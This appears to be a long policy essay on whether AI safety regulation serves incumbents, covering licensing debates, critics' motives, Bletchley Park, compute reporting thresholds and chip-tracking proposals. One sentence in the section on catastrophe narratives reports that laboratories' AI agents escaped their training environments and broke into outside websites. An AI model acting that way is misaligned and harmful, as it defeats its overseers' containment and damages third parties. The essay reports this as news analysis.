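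When he turned to AI, he had no such rule to show. He put up a headline about Altman's Senate testimony and said that the incumbents were spreading a negative message about open source because they knew it was their biggest threat. The best support for this comes from OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said in March 2023, in a remark Mollman quotes, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping its work closed, though he expected that to change. The remark shows that OpenAI kept secrets partly to stay ahead, but not that it wanted a law to stop other people from publishing their models.

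Gurley ended by crediting Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. In *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong* (Blank, 2023), the entrepreneur Steve Blank wrote that this was bad advice for start-ups entering regulated markets. A start-up that stays away from Washington leaves incumbents to shape the rules, which was Gurley's original complaint.

### Howard's case against control of models

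Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had seen the paper before publication. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) began as a review meant to find flaws in the paper, and Yonadav Shavit, one of the paper's authors, helped him sharpen the criticism.

Howard argues that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A developer who must guarantee safety therefore has to keep the weights private and offer the public only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company still have the full model, so they can retrain it, use it without restrictions and build its successor faster than anyone outside. If AI becomes extremely powerful, groups with that access could become more powerful than any state, and a licensing board that chose those groups might be the most powerful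 body in the world.

He argues that if AI turned out to be merely useful, the rules would be unnecessary and might produce "some regulatory capture of a fairly valuable product space", which would be a shame, "but we can live with it". So his serious objection applies only if AI becomes about as powerful as the safety advocates fear. Andreessen's case against licensing depends heavily on that fear being groundless, so it would be hard to accept both arguments in full.

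Howard also doubts that controls would hold. Outsiders could steal a model, bribe an employee or spend about $100 million to train their own, which hundreds of large companies could afford. Volunteers might train one by pooling the graphics chips in their gaming computers. He thinks a government would have to monitor personal computers to prevent this, which he considers unacceptable.

Howard's argument about theft weakens his claim that developing a model cannot itself be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. If thieves can easily copy the weights, then developing the model creates a risk. Anderljung and colleagues gave this reason for considering licences for development. A rule on large training runs could still be useful even if it missed a network of hobbyists, which Howard admits would be difficult to organise.

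Howard's alternative is to publish models and let the rest of society use them for defence. That works well if defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. In software, a programmer who finds a flaw can often fix it for everyone at once. Defence is harder in biology, and Howard concedes that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, though a smaller one than restricting every computing device. The comparison favours openness only if controlling frontier models requires controlling every device. It might not, at least for some years, because training runs need enormous data centres.

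Howard supported some rules: regulation of high-risk uses, labels describing how developers built their models and data, and a duty to disclose when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, with audits beforehand in some cases.

### The quarrel of October 2023

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post of 29 October 2023 (reproduced by DailyAI) that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He accused Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with whom he had shared computing's Turing Award, of giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open research. He warned that if open-source AI disappeared, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control everyone's "entire digital diet". In the post, he named no bill or meeting that would let readers check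 the charge.

Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (quoted in LinuxInsider, *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*). He called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, although SiliconANGLE (2023) noted that he favoured "thoughtful regulation". The interview came out on 30 October, the day President Biden signed an executive order that required reports on large models but did not require licences.

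Hinton answered that he had left Google that May to speak freely about the threat, and called his departure "a datapoint that does not fit this conspiracy theory". This is a good reply to Ng, because one of the companies' most famous researchers would hardly have needed to leave to voice a fear they had invented. Nor did the leaders of all the large companies express that fear in public. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, although Microsoft's chief technology officer had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction.

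Hinton's reply does not answer LeCun's version of the charge. According to Business Insider, LeCun told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" firms that wanted to protect their business. This makes them the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, which already assumes that the Baptists are sincere. To answer LeCun, Hinton would have had to show that the rules he wanted would not favour the incumbents, and where he worked is irrelevant to that.

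Hassabis told CNBC that his company was not seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. Any company would deny this, so his denial is weak evidence, and LeCun's accusation is about equally weak.

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no post at a leading laboratory. That October he and Hinton joined other researchers in asking governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable future models. He shared LeCun's fear of concentrated power, but proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories under multilateral oversight. He has since launched such an organisation, LawZero, with $30 million (Fortune, 2025). LawZero would earn nothing from a licence that shut start-ups out of the chatbot market. Andreessen might still say that Bengio is now paid to worry, since donors probably give more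 when the danger looks serious.

*Frontier AI Regulation* was also written mostly by people who did not work for a company that would have needed a licence. Howard pointed out that some of them belonged to organisations funded by investors in OpenAI and Google. That funding is a reason to read the paper carefully, but a much weaker tie than a salary from a licensed firm.

On 31 October, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness signed by LeCun and Ng, among others. The signatories acknowledged that open models can be abused, but said the same of proprietary ones, and argued that openness lets outsiders find faults. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. The statement omitted the accusations about motives that LeCun and Ng had made that week. This made its case stronger, because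 a reader could accept all of it and still believe that Altman was sincere in his Senate testimony.

### What the critics stood to gain

Andreessen ended his essay by saying that he and his firm were thrilled to back as many AI builders as they could. In hostile margin notes on the essay, Alan Jacobs complained that Andreessen questioned everyone's motives except his own, though he would grow richer as AI succeeded. TechCrunch had reported in April 2023 that Andreessen's firm was also buying shares in OpenAI, so a cartel might have benefited part of his portfolio. But most venture investors need a steady supply of start-ups that can still challenge the leaders. Gurley's firm was a venture investor of this kind, and Ng ran a fund that starts AI companies.

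Howard had much less at stake when he wrote. According to the fast.ai essay *What on earth is going on with AI?*, the organization had funded itself and had no commercial activity or grants. His argument is also the most detailed of the group's and depends least on its author having no financial interest.

Meta had the largest stake. Because it earned its money from advertising, it could give away its Llama models at little cost to its main business while making it harder for OpenAI and Google to charge for theirs. A limit on open weights would have undermined that strategy. Meta was also an incumbent, with far more money than the start-ups critics usually spoke for. LeCun may well have believed everything he wrote; he called the idea that only a few companies could be trusted with AI "incredibly arrogant", in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism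 is overblown*. But he also worked for an incumbent, and his post accused three of its competitors. By December, The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) was describing technology leaders on both sides as lobbying hard for rules that favoured them.

Meta's commitment to open source later weakened. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended similar caution in 2023, but Zuckerberg wanted Meta, not a regulator, to make the choice. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025.

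OpenAI and Google moved the other way, at least in public, when they signed a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, along with Meta and Microsoft. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that the letter was organised by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models as well as closed ones. The signatures fit badly with Gurley's picture of incumbents campaigning against open source, but they are weak evidence against it because a company can praise open models without publishing its best one.

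That same month Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight that would test models before release. Reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become binding. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) compared the body to FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Start-ups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder than the leading laboratories would, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The proposal doesn't prove that Hassabis wanted such a system when LeCun accused him. But a body funded by the firms it tests is clearly at risk of capture, so the proposal gave critics a more concrete example than the mostly hypothetical ones they had in 2023.

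### How far the arguments reach

The critics often spoke of "regulation" when their arguments concerned licences, or of open source when their arguments would have counted against any law.

| Argument | Who made it | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| A licensing system would protect incumbents from new rivals | Andreessen, Howard, Ng | Licensing and other powers to refuse permission |
| Open models are the incumbents' main competition | Gurley, Ng, LeCun | Limits on open weights |
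| Keeping full models inside a few firms concentrates power | Howard, LeCun | Licensing and limits on open weights |
| Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe | Howard | Any duty to make the model itself safe, with or without a licence |
| Existing law already forbids the harmful uses | Andreessen | Nearly any new rule |
| AI will not turn on humanity | Andreessen | Any rule justified by that danger |
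| Industries acquire the regulation that governs them | Gurley, quoting Stigler | Any rule |

Only the arguments in the first three rows concern capture in Stigler's sense. They are weak objections to a duty to publish test results, because an open-weight developer can publish results as easily as a closed one and no board has to approve anything. The arguments from existing law and from the absence of danger would defeat even that duty, but they are not about capture, since their merit does not depend on whether any company has lobbied for a safety rule.

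Gurley's general principle is too broad. If industries acquire all regulation, they would also acquire the compulsory disclosure of political money that he called for in the same appearance. He evidently thought that some rules could avoid capture, and rules that expose influence seem a reasonable place to start.

A year later several of these critics opposed California's SB 1047, which would not have required a licence, so their objections went beyond licensing. Howard, at least, had said in advance which other measures he would accept. He welcomed disclosure about models and their uses but objected to surveillance built into chips, even though it would not require anyone to get permission. He worried about what governments would do with the information and whose computers they would eventually have to watch.

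## AI ethics scholars on who sets the agenda

Most of the investors and developers who attacked licensing in 2023 wanted fewer rules for AI, but another group of critics wanted more. These critics, mainly academics, former Google researchers and digital-rights campaigners, worried about what automated systems already do to people, such as rejecting job applicants or cutting off welfare payments. They object that talk of human extinction lets AI companies pick the subject of the debate, and that whoever does so will probably end up writing the rules.

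Some of them call this regulatory capture, often loosely. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* used the term for powerful companies having disproportionate influence over official policy, but such influence alone does not amount to capture. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, see capture in the EU's AI Act because it puts growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare, and they propose an openly anti-capitalist policy instead. They state their theory of the public interest, as Carpenter and Moss ask of anyone who alleges capture. But a reader who thinks growth serves the public will see an ordinary political disagreement rather than capture.

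### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published its letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental impact of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March through DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded.

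DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to the "people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quoted the statement's list of harms: exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The scholars wanted regulators to require transparency and accountability and to prevent exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the open letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, and noted that they had proposed these in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations.

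Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million. Elon Musk signed the letter. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, and he started a rival company, xAI, in 2023, so a pause might well have helped him catch up.

That would be a challenger's motive, though, and the letter is a poor example of the leading companies setting the agenda. The letter, reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, says that decisions about civilization's future "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and Altman opposed the pause.

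The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 fits the complaint better. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Demis Hassabis signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others (Goudarzi, 2023). It proposed no measures, so signing it did not commit a company to any action.

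Gebru had explained the week before why a company might welcome this kind of talk. The idea that a language model could one day think for itself, she said in remarks reported by Fortune (2023), "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool". The builder can then blame the tool for whatever goes wrong. The argument has some force, but a developer that has publicly called its product dangerous will also find it harder to tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the damage.

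Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, criticised Hinton's warnings that same month. In its interview with her, Fast Company presented Hinton's alarm as a distraction from more pressing threats and reported that Google had pushed her out in 2019, partly because she had organised employees against a Pentagon contract. She told Context that privacy laws and labour organising offered the best chance of curbing the technology companies, and that meaningful regulation would come when the people most at risk of harm had built enough power to demand it.

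A strict privacy law would limit what a company could collect as soon as it took effect, which could be why an executive might prefer to discuss extinction. However, many of the people who signed the statement had no product to protect, and the executives' signatures alone don't show why they signed.

### Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two days before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade union federations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, sent an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quoted their complaint that the event was about the remote risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted attention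 for people fired or unfairly profiled for a loan by an algorithm, and people living under biometric surveillance.

Their complaint about who was in the room was largely fair. According to AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, the institute's executive director, Amba Kak, was one of only three civil-society representatives at the table. The British Trades Union Congress said unions had been denied proper representation. The government had not shut its critics out, however, since AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League all appear on the official guest list.

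Scientific American also pointed to the summit's vocabulary. The official schedule used the phrase "frontier AI", which echoed the name of the industry's own Frontier Model Forum. This is weaker evidence, because *Frontier AI Regulation*, most of whose authors came from outside the companies, had used the word "frontier" before the companies announced their forum.

On the first day, a dozen of the civil-society guests published their own demands in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They asked governments to start by enforcing existing law. They also wanted laws requiring independent testing at every stage of development and use, legal liability and redress for people harmed, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions. They wrote that companies should not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think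 tank that works on extreme risks, so the demands did not come only from people who dismissed such risks.

Kak spoke to the government leaders and company executives on the second day, mainly about the concentration of power (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). Building ever larger models increases demand for things that few companies control: Nvidia's chips, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the data that large platforms hold. She welcomed President Biden's request that the Federal Trade Commission consider rules to ensure fair competition in AI. AI Now had already covered the concentration of power in its April 2023 report, *Confronting Tech Power*. It returned to the subject in *Artificial Power*, which argues that the public cannot hold the industry accountable without confronting that power.

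Sunak had just announced that companies would let outsiders test models before release. Kak thought this was progress, but said the voluntary agreement would remain "fragile" until legislatures made it law. She said developers must not release systems widely without showing that they had dealt with the risks.

Someone would have to judge whether a developer had shown enough to meet Kak's standard, and be able to refuse permission, much as a licensing body does. The industry she considered too powerful would have strong reason to influence whoever held that power. Her colleague Sarah Myers West had already warned that licences might be too easy to get. Kak's partial answer was that the evaluators must have the money, access and legal protection to be independent.

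Mitchell, who was attending a forum in the United States, went further than most critics. She began to suspect risk-based regulation itself because so many companies had readily agreed to it. She preferred to start from people's rights and ask how to protect them. The companies' agreement might be a warning sign, but companies also agree to sensible proposals.

At the summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration agreeing to keep discussing how to deploy AI safely. Neither the declaration nor the testing agreement could keep a start-up out of the market. The critics feared that voluntary testing would take the place of a law.

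### Safety techniques in place of law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how companies could bring this about. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing networks and copyright. A firm can design its technology so that an existing law is hard to apply, which Wu called avoidance, or it can try to change the law, which Wu thought of mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that a single technique can do both while the company presents it as protecting the public.

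Their examples of avoidance concern data. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to compare encrypted records, which let Google learn whether people who saw an advertisement online later bought the product in a shop. Google said the encryption kept each company from seeing the other's personal data, and a company can argue that privacy law does not apply to encrypted data. Federated learning, another example, trains a model on users' own devices and sends back only the resulting updates. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that techniques of this kind would make it hard to give regulators the direct access to datasets that the draft AI Act required. Synthetic data, which a computer generates, may escape rules on consent and copyright. Adobe advertised its Firefly image generator as respecting copyright, although up to 14 percent of the training images may have come from another company's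 model that had learned from real-world data.

Yew and Judge discuss open-source releases, evaluations and alignment (methods for making a model behave as people intend) as ways of changing the law. In 2021, Google asked for the AI Act to exempt open-source software, and the final Act does, though not for high-risk systems. Yew and Judge worry that large firms will call a model "open" to escape rules, as Meta might with Llama, whose openness is disputed.

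The evaluations example is the most persuasive. Leading developers promise to add specified safeguards if tests find a specified dangerous ability in a model. They describe the tests as rigorous when they want governments to rely on these promises, but describe the science of testing as immature when a legislature considers binding rules. OpenAI called it "nascent" in a 2023 response to the US government. In 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave its immaturity as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" in California. The two descriptions are compatible, since a test can be useful before anyone knows enough to write it into a statute. But developers could repeat the argument for waiting for as long as the science keeps changing, which may be indefinitely.

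The alignment example is weaker because it comes from the European Parliament's archive unit, which does not regulate AI. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model checks outputs against written principles, and the unit wrote that the method "ensures" that the AI follows them. Yew and Judge fear that officials will mistake this kind of automatic checking for oversight and overlook the workers behind the system and the company that should be liable.

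Yew and Judge say the techniques may still protect people. They show that companies can use the techniques to resist oversight and have cited them when asking for lighter rules, but they rarely show that this weakened a particular law. The open-source exemption is their closest example, and many people with no tie to Google also wanted it.

This kind of corrosive capture does not depend on fear of extinction. Yew and Judge cite Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to steer governments towards voluntary principles on bias and fairness. If Ochigame is right, companies used the ethics scholars' own subject this way before they used warnings of catastrophe.

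### Whether catastrophe crowds out other harms

The complaint returned in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent tests before release. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that "once again we're talking about existential risk" at the expense of dangers that exist today. She cited military AI, which is already used to help kill people. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, listed surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and hacking incidents as other subjects the companies would rather avoid. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

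Hacking fits awkwardly on that list. The same story reported that the laboratories' own AI agents had left their training environments and broken into outside websites, which is both a present harm and a small version of the loss of control over AI that some people have warned about.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite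 real headlines in one newspaper's style so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter. The catastrophe headlines did raise the perceived ability of AI to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were smaller or less consistent:

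| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| AI's capability (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Testing many hypotheses makes it more likely that some will look true by chance. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, only the increase of 0.18 in Study 1 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed the usual cutoff. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. The p-value reported for the effect on impact in Study 3 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. The headlines might have lowered that rating slightly, but a fall as large as Study 2's looks unlikely.

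In Study 3, participants in every group also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* took the experiments to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the participants read a few headlines once and could rate every danger highly, while a legislature has limited time and must postpone some bills. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich news release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

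*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and found little sign that they think only of catastrophe. Each expert chose three of 24 risks as top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power, AI Now's main concern, with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 percent, so even the leading concern was only about twice as popular as chance would predict. These are the priorities of experts, who don't set the legislative calendar.

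The evidence about governments is thinner. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, a chapter of the 2025 report, argues that fears of existential risk "often eclipsed" material harms in policy fights and drew attention away from enforcing existing law. It cites one Politico article about Sunak's plans to support this. Britain is probably the best example for the claim, since Sunak devoted a summit to frontier models and gave unions little part in it.

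The American evidence in the same chapter suggests the opposite. AI Now calls Biden's executive order of October 2023 a "bright spot" because it gave people ways to hold the government accountable for its own use of AI. Vice President Kamala Harris, speaking in London during the summit, described people already harmed by faulty and discriminatory systems. Washington acted on other harms even though official concern about extinction was then near its height.

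Those measures fared worse after the concern faded. President Trump, who has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", revoked Biden's order in January 2025 as part of an effort to remove barriers to innovation. The European Commission dropped its planned AI Liability Directive the next month. AI Now blames the European retreat on a rightward shift among voters, security worries and pressure from Trump. If fear of catastrophe had been the main obstacle to rules on present harms, governments should have passed more of those rules once they stopped talking about catastrophe.

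A defender of the agenda claim could answer that 2023 was when Congress might have acted, and that it spent the time on licences and superintelligence. That is possible, but Congress did not pass a licensing law either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that the release of ChatGPT may explain both the investment boom and the alarm. If so, the alarm need not have caused the hype that critics blame on it.

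### Where both sides want the same rules

Some researchers reject the choice between present and future harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can make other existential dangers worse, even if nobody builds a system that escapes control. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the pause letter cited, made a similar point to Reuters about climate change. The civil-society guests at Bletchley argued that governments unable to deal with today's problems would be unprepared for tomorrow's.

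The two sides' demands overlap considerably. Both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the Bletchley communiqué called for outsiders to examine models and for regulators to punish offenders. An inspector with a legal right to examine a company's models and records could look for discrimination as well as for help with biological weapons. Liability would also give developers a reason to prevent both. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argues that the two camps share an opponent in companies that lobby against regulation, including Meta and IBM.

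The overlap is greatest in legal powers and smallest in what inspectors would test. Testing whether a frontier model can design a pathogen does not show whether a bank's loan software treats applicants fairly. That software may be far too small for a compute threshold to cover, and an agency that spends its whole budget on the largest models will never inspect it. Privacy rules and protections for the workers who label training data would need separate laws.

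Antitrust policy could bring the two sides into direct conflict. Breaking up the companies whose dominance Kak objected to could leave regulators with more developers to inspect, and Altman had considered it an advantage that there were few.

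## Reporting large training runs and tracking chips

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which AI Now praised for its rules on the government's own use of AI, also imposed the first federal requirement aimed at the largest models. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, but they did not need its approval. If the charge of regulatory capture applies to monitoring measures, it should apply to this one or to the later proposals to track the chips that train such models.

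### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was, or could easily be modified to be, very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

A company had to report its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to report the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Until NIST published guidance on testing, a company had to report any results it had on biological weapons, software attacks, influence over events and self-replication. The order did not set a passing score for models.

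The duty applied above an interim compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip in late 2023, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore have taken about 69 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 20,000 chips. Renting the chips at $2 to $4 an hour would have cost between $140 million and $280 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

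A separate rule required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre with fast connections between its machines, to report its location and total computing power. Such a cluster would contain roughly 100,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10^26-operation training run in a month. The rule would have applied to data-centre owners who trained no models themselves.

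The Commerce Department sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Under the rule, companies would email the department each quarter about any large run or cluster planned for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department would keep the answers confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced", and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold.

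Commerce estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. At $200 an hour, each company would pay about $67,000 a year, or 0.05% of the cost of the cheapest training run above the threshold. Even if the true burden were ten times Commerce's estimate, the paperwork would not have kept out anyone who could afford the training.

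### Checks on cloud customers

The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign customer who trained a model large enough to help with serious cyberattacks. Their foreign resellers would have to check customers' identities, much as banks do, and keep records of names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. A cloud company would have to stop supplying a reseller that did not report its customers' large training runs. President Trump had ordered similar identity checks in January 2021, at the end of his first term. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalised it when Biden left office.

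These checks raise a competition problem that the developers' own reports do not. Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also sell AI models, so a foreign start-up's plans might pass through a competitor on their way to the government. But the cloud company would already know a good deal about a customer that rented thousands of its chips. An identity-checking system would cost a small cloud company more, relative to its size, than it would cost Amazon. The order also let Commerce exempt particular resellers or types of account, and lobbyists could have sought these exemptions. Any barrier would have mainly affected competition in the cloud market, and only indirectly in the market for models.

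### The objections to the threshold

Four days after Biden signed the order, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and a group of founders, investors and researchers wrote to him. They argued that the definition of a dual-use model was broad enough to burden small companies with requirements suited to the largest ones, and that open-source AI would suffer.

The definition was broad, but the threshold was high enough to exclude Meta's Llama 2, a leading open-weight model of the time. Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter per token, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. An open-weight developer above the threshold could also have complied easily, since it could have reported that it had published the weights when asked who held them.

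The letter's concern about what the threshold might become was better founded. The order let Commerce redefine the covered models without going back to Congress, so a later secretary could have lowered the threshold. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) also objected to computing thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

Even if nobody lowers the threshold, it will cover more companies as computation gets cheaper. If the cost of an operation halves every two and a half years, the $140 million run will cost $35 million after five years. Commerce expected the number of covered companies to grow and said that updating the threshold might limit this. Without an update, the newly covered companies would have faced only the paperwork, which would have cost about 0.2 percent as much as a $35 million run. The threshold would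 be a serious barrier only if the reporting requirement became a requirement to get permission.

It did not do so while the order lasted. The order also commissioned a study of open-weight models. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency advised against restricting them for the time being, and recommended that the government collect evidence on their risks and be ready to act if the risks grew.

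Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Commerce never finalised the rule. The developers had answered a survey before their federal duty to report ended. California passed a disclosure law later in 2025.

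### How to find out where a chip is

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China. Smugglers have evaded this requirement by buying chips through companies in other countries. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report.

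Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), which would make companies verify where exported AI chips are. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose the type (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

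Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods for tracking chips. Inspectors can visit the data centre and count the chips, the company can attest that the chips are still there, or the chips can respond to a signal.

The third method, often called a ping, relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and light travels at *c*, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2. A reply to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply,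 but cannot make it look nearer without extracting the key.

A chip with no outside connection cannot respond to a ping, so someone would have to inspect it. A ping also does not show who is using the chip, and a Chinese company could rent time on one that had never left Malaysia.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so a smuggler who knew the date could return the chips before the audit. She also assumes that the chip industry lobbied for the longer deadlines in the 2026 text. That would be a small example of companies weakening a rule, but her only evidence is the change itself.

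### Who would pay, and who objected

Chipmakers would pay to develop the software, and data centres abroad would have to respond to the signals or admit inspectors. Both would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Since the bill covers only exported chips, an American start-up that rents computers in Virginia would have nothing new to do. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that also excludes consumer hardware, which addresses Howard's fear that controls on AI would require surveillance of personal computers.

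The heaviest duties would therefore fall on Nvidia, the dominant seller, and not on newcomers to the model market. In March 2026 its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. As a co-sponsor of the bill, Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia did not put the assurance in writing. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigned for the bill, says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia has called location software "technically feasible to develop".

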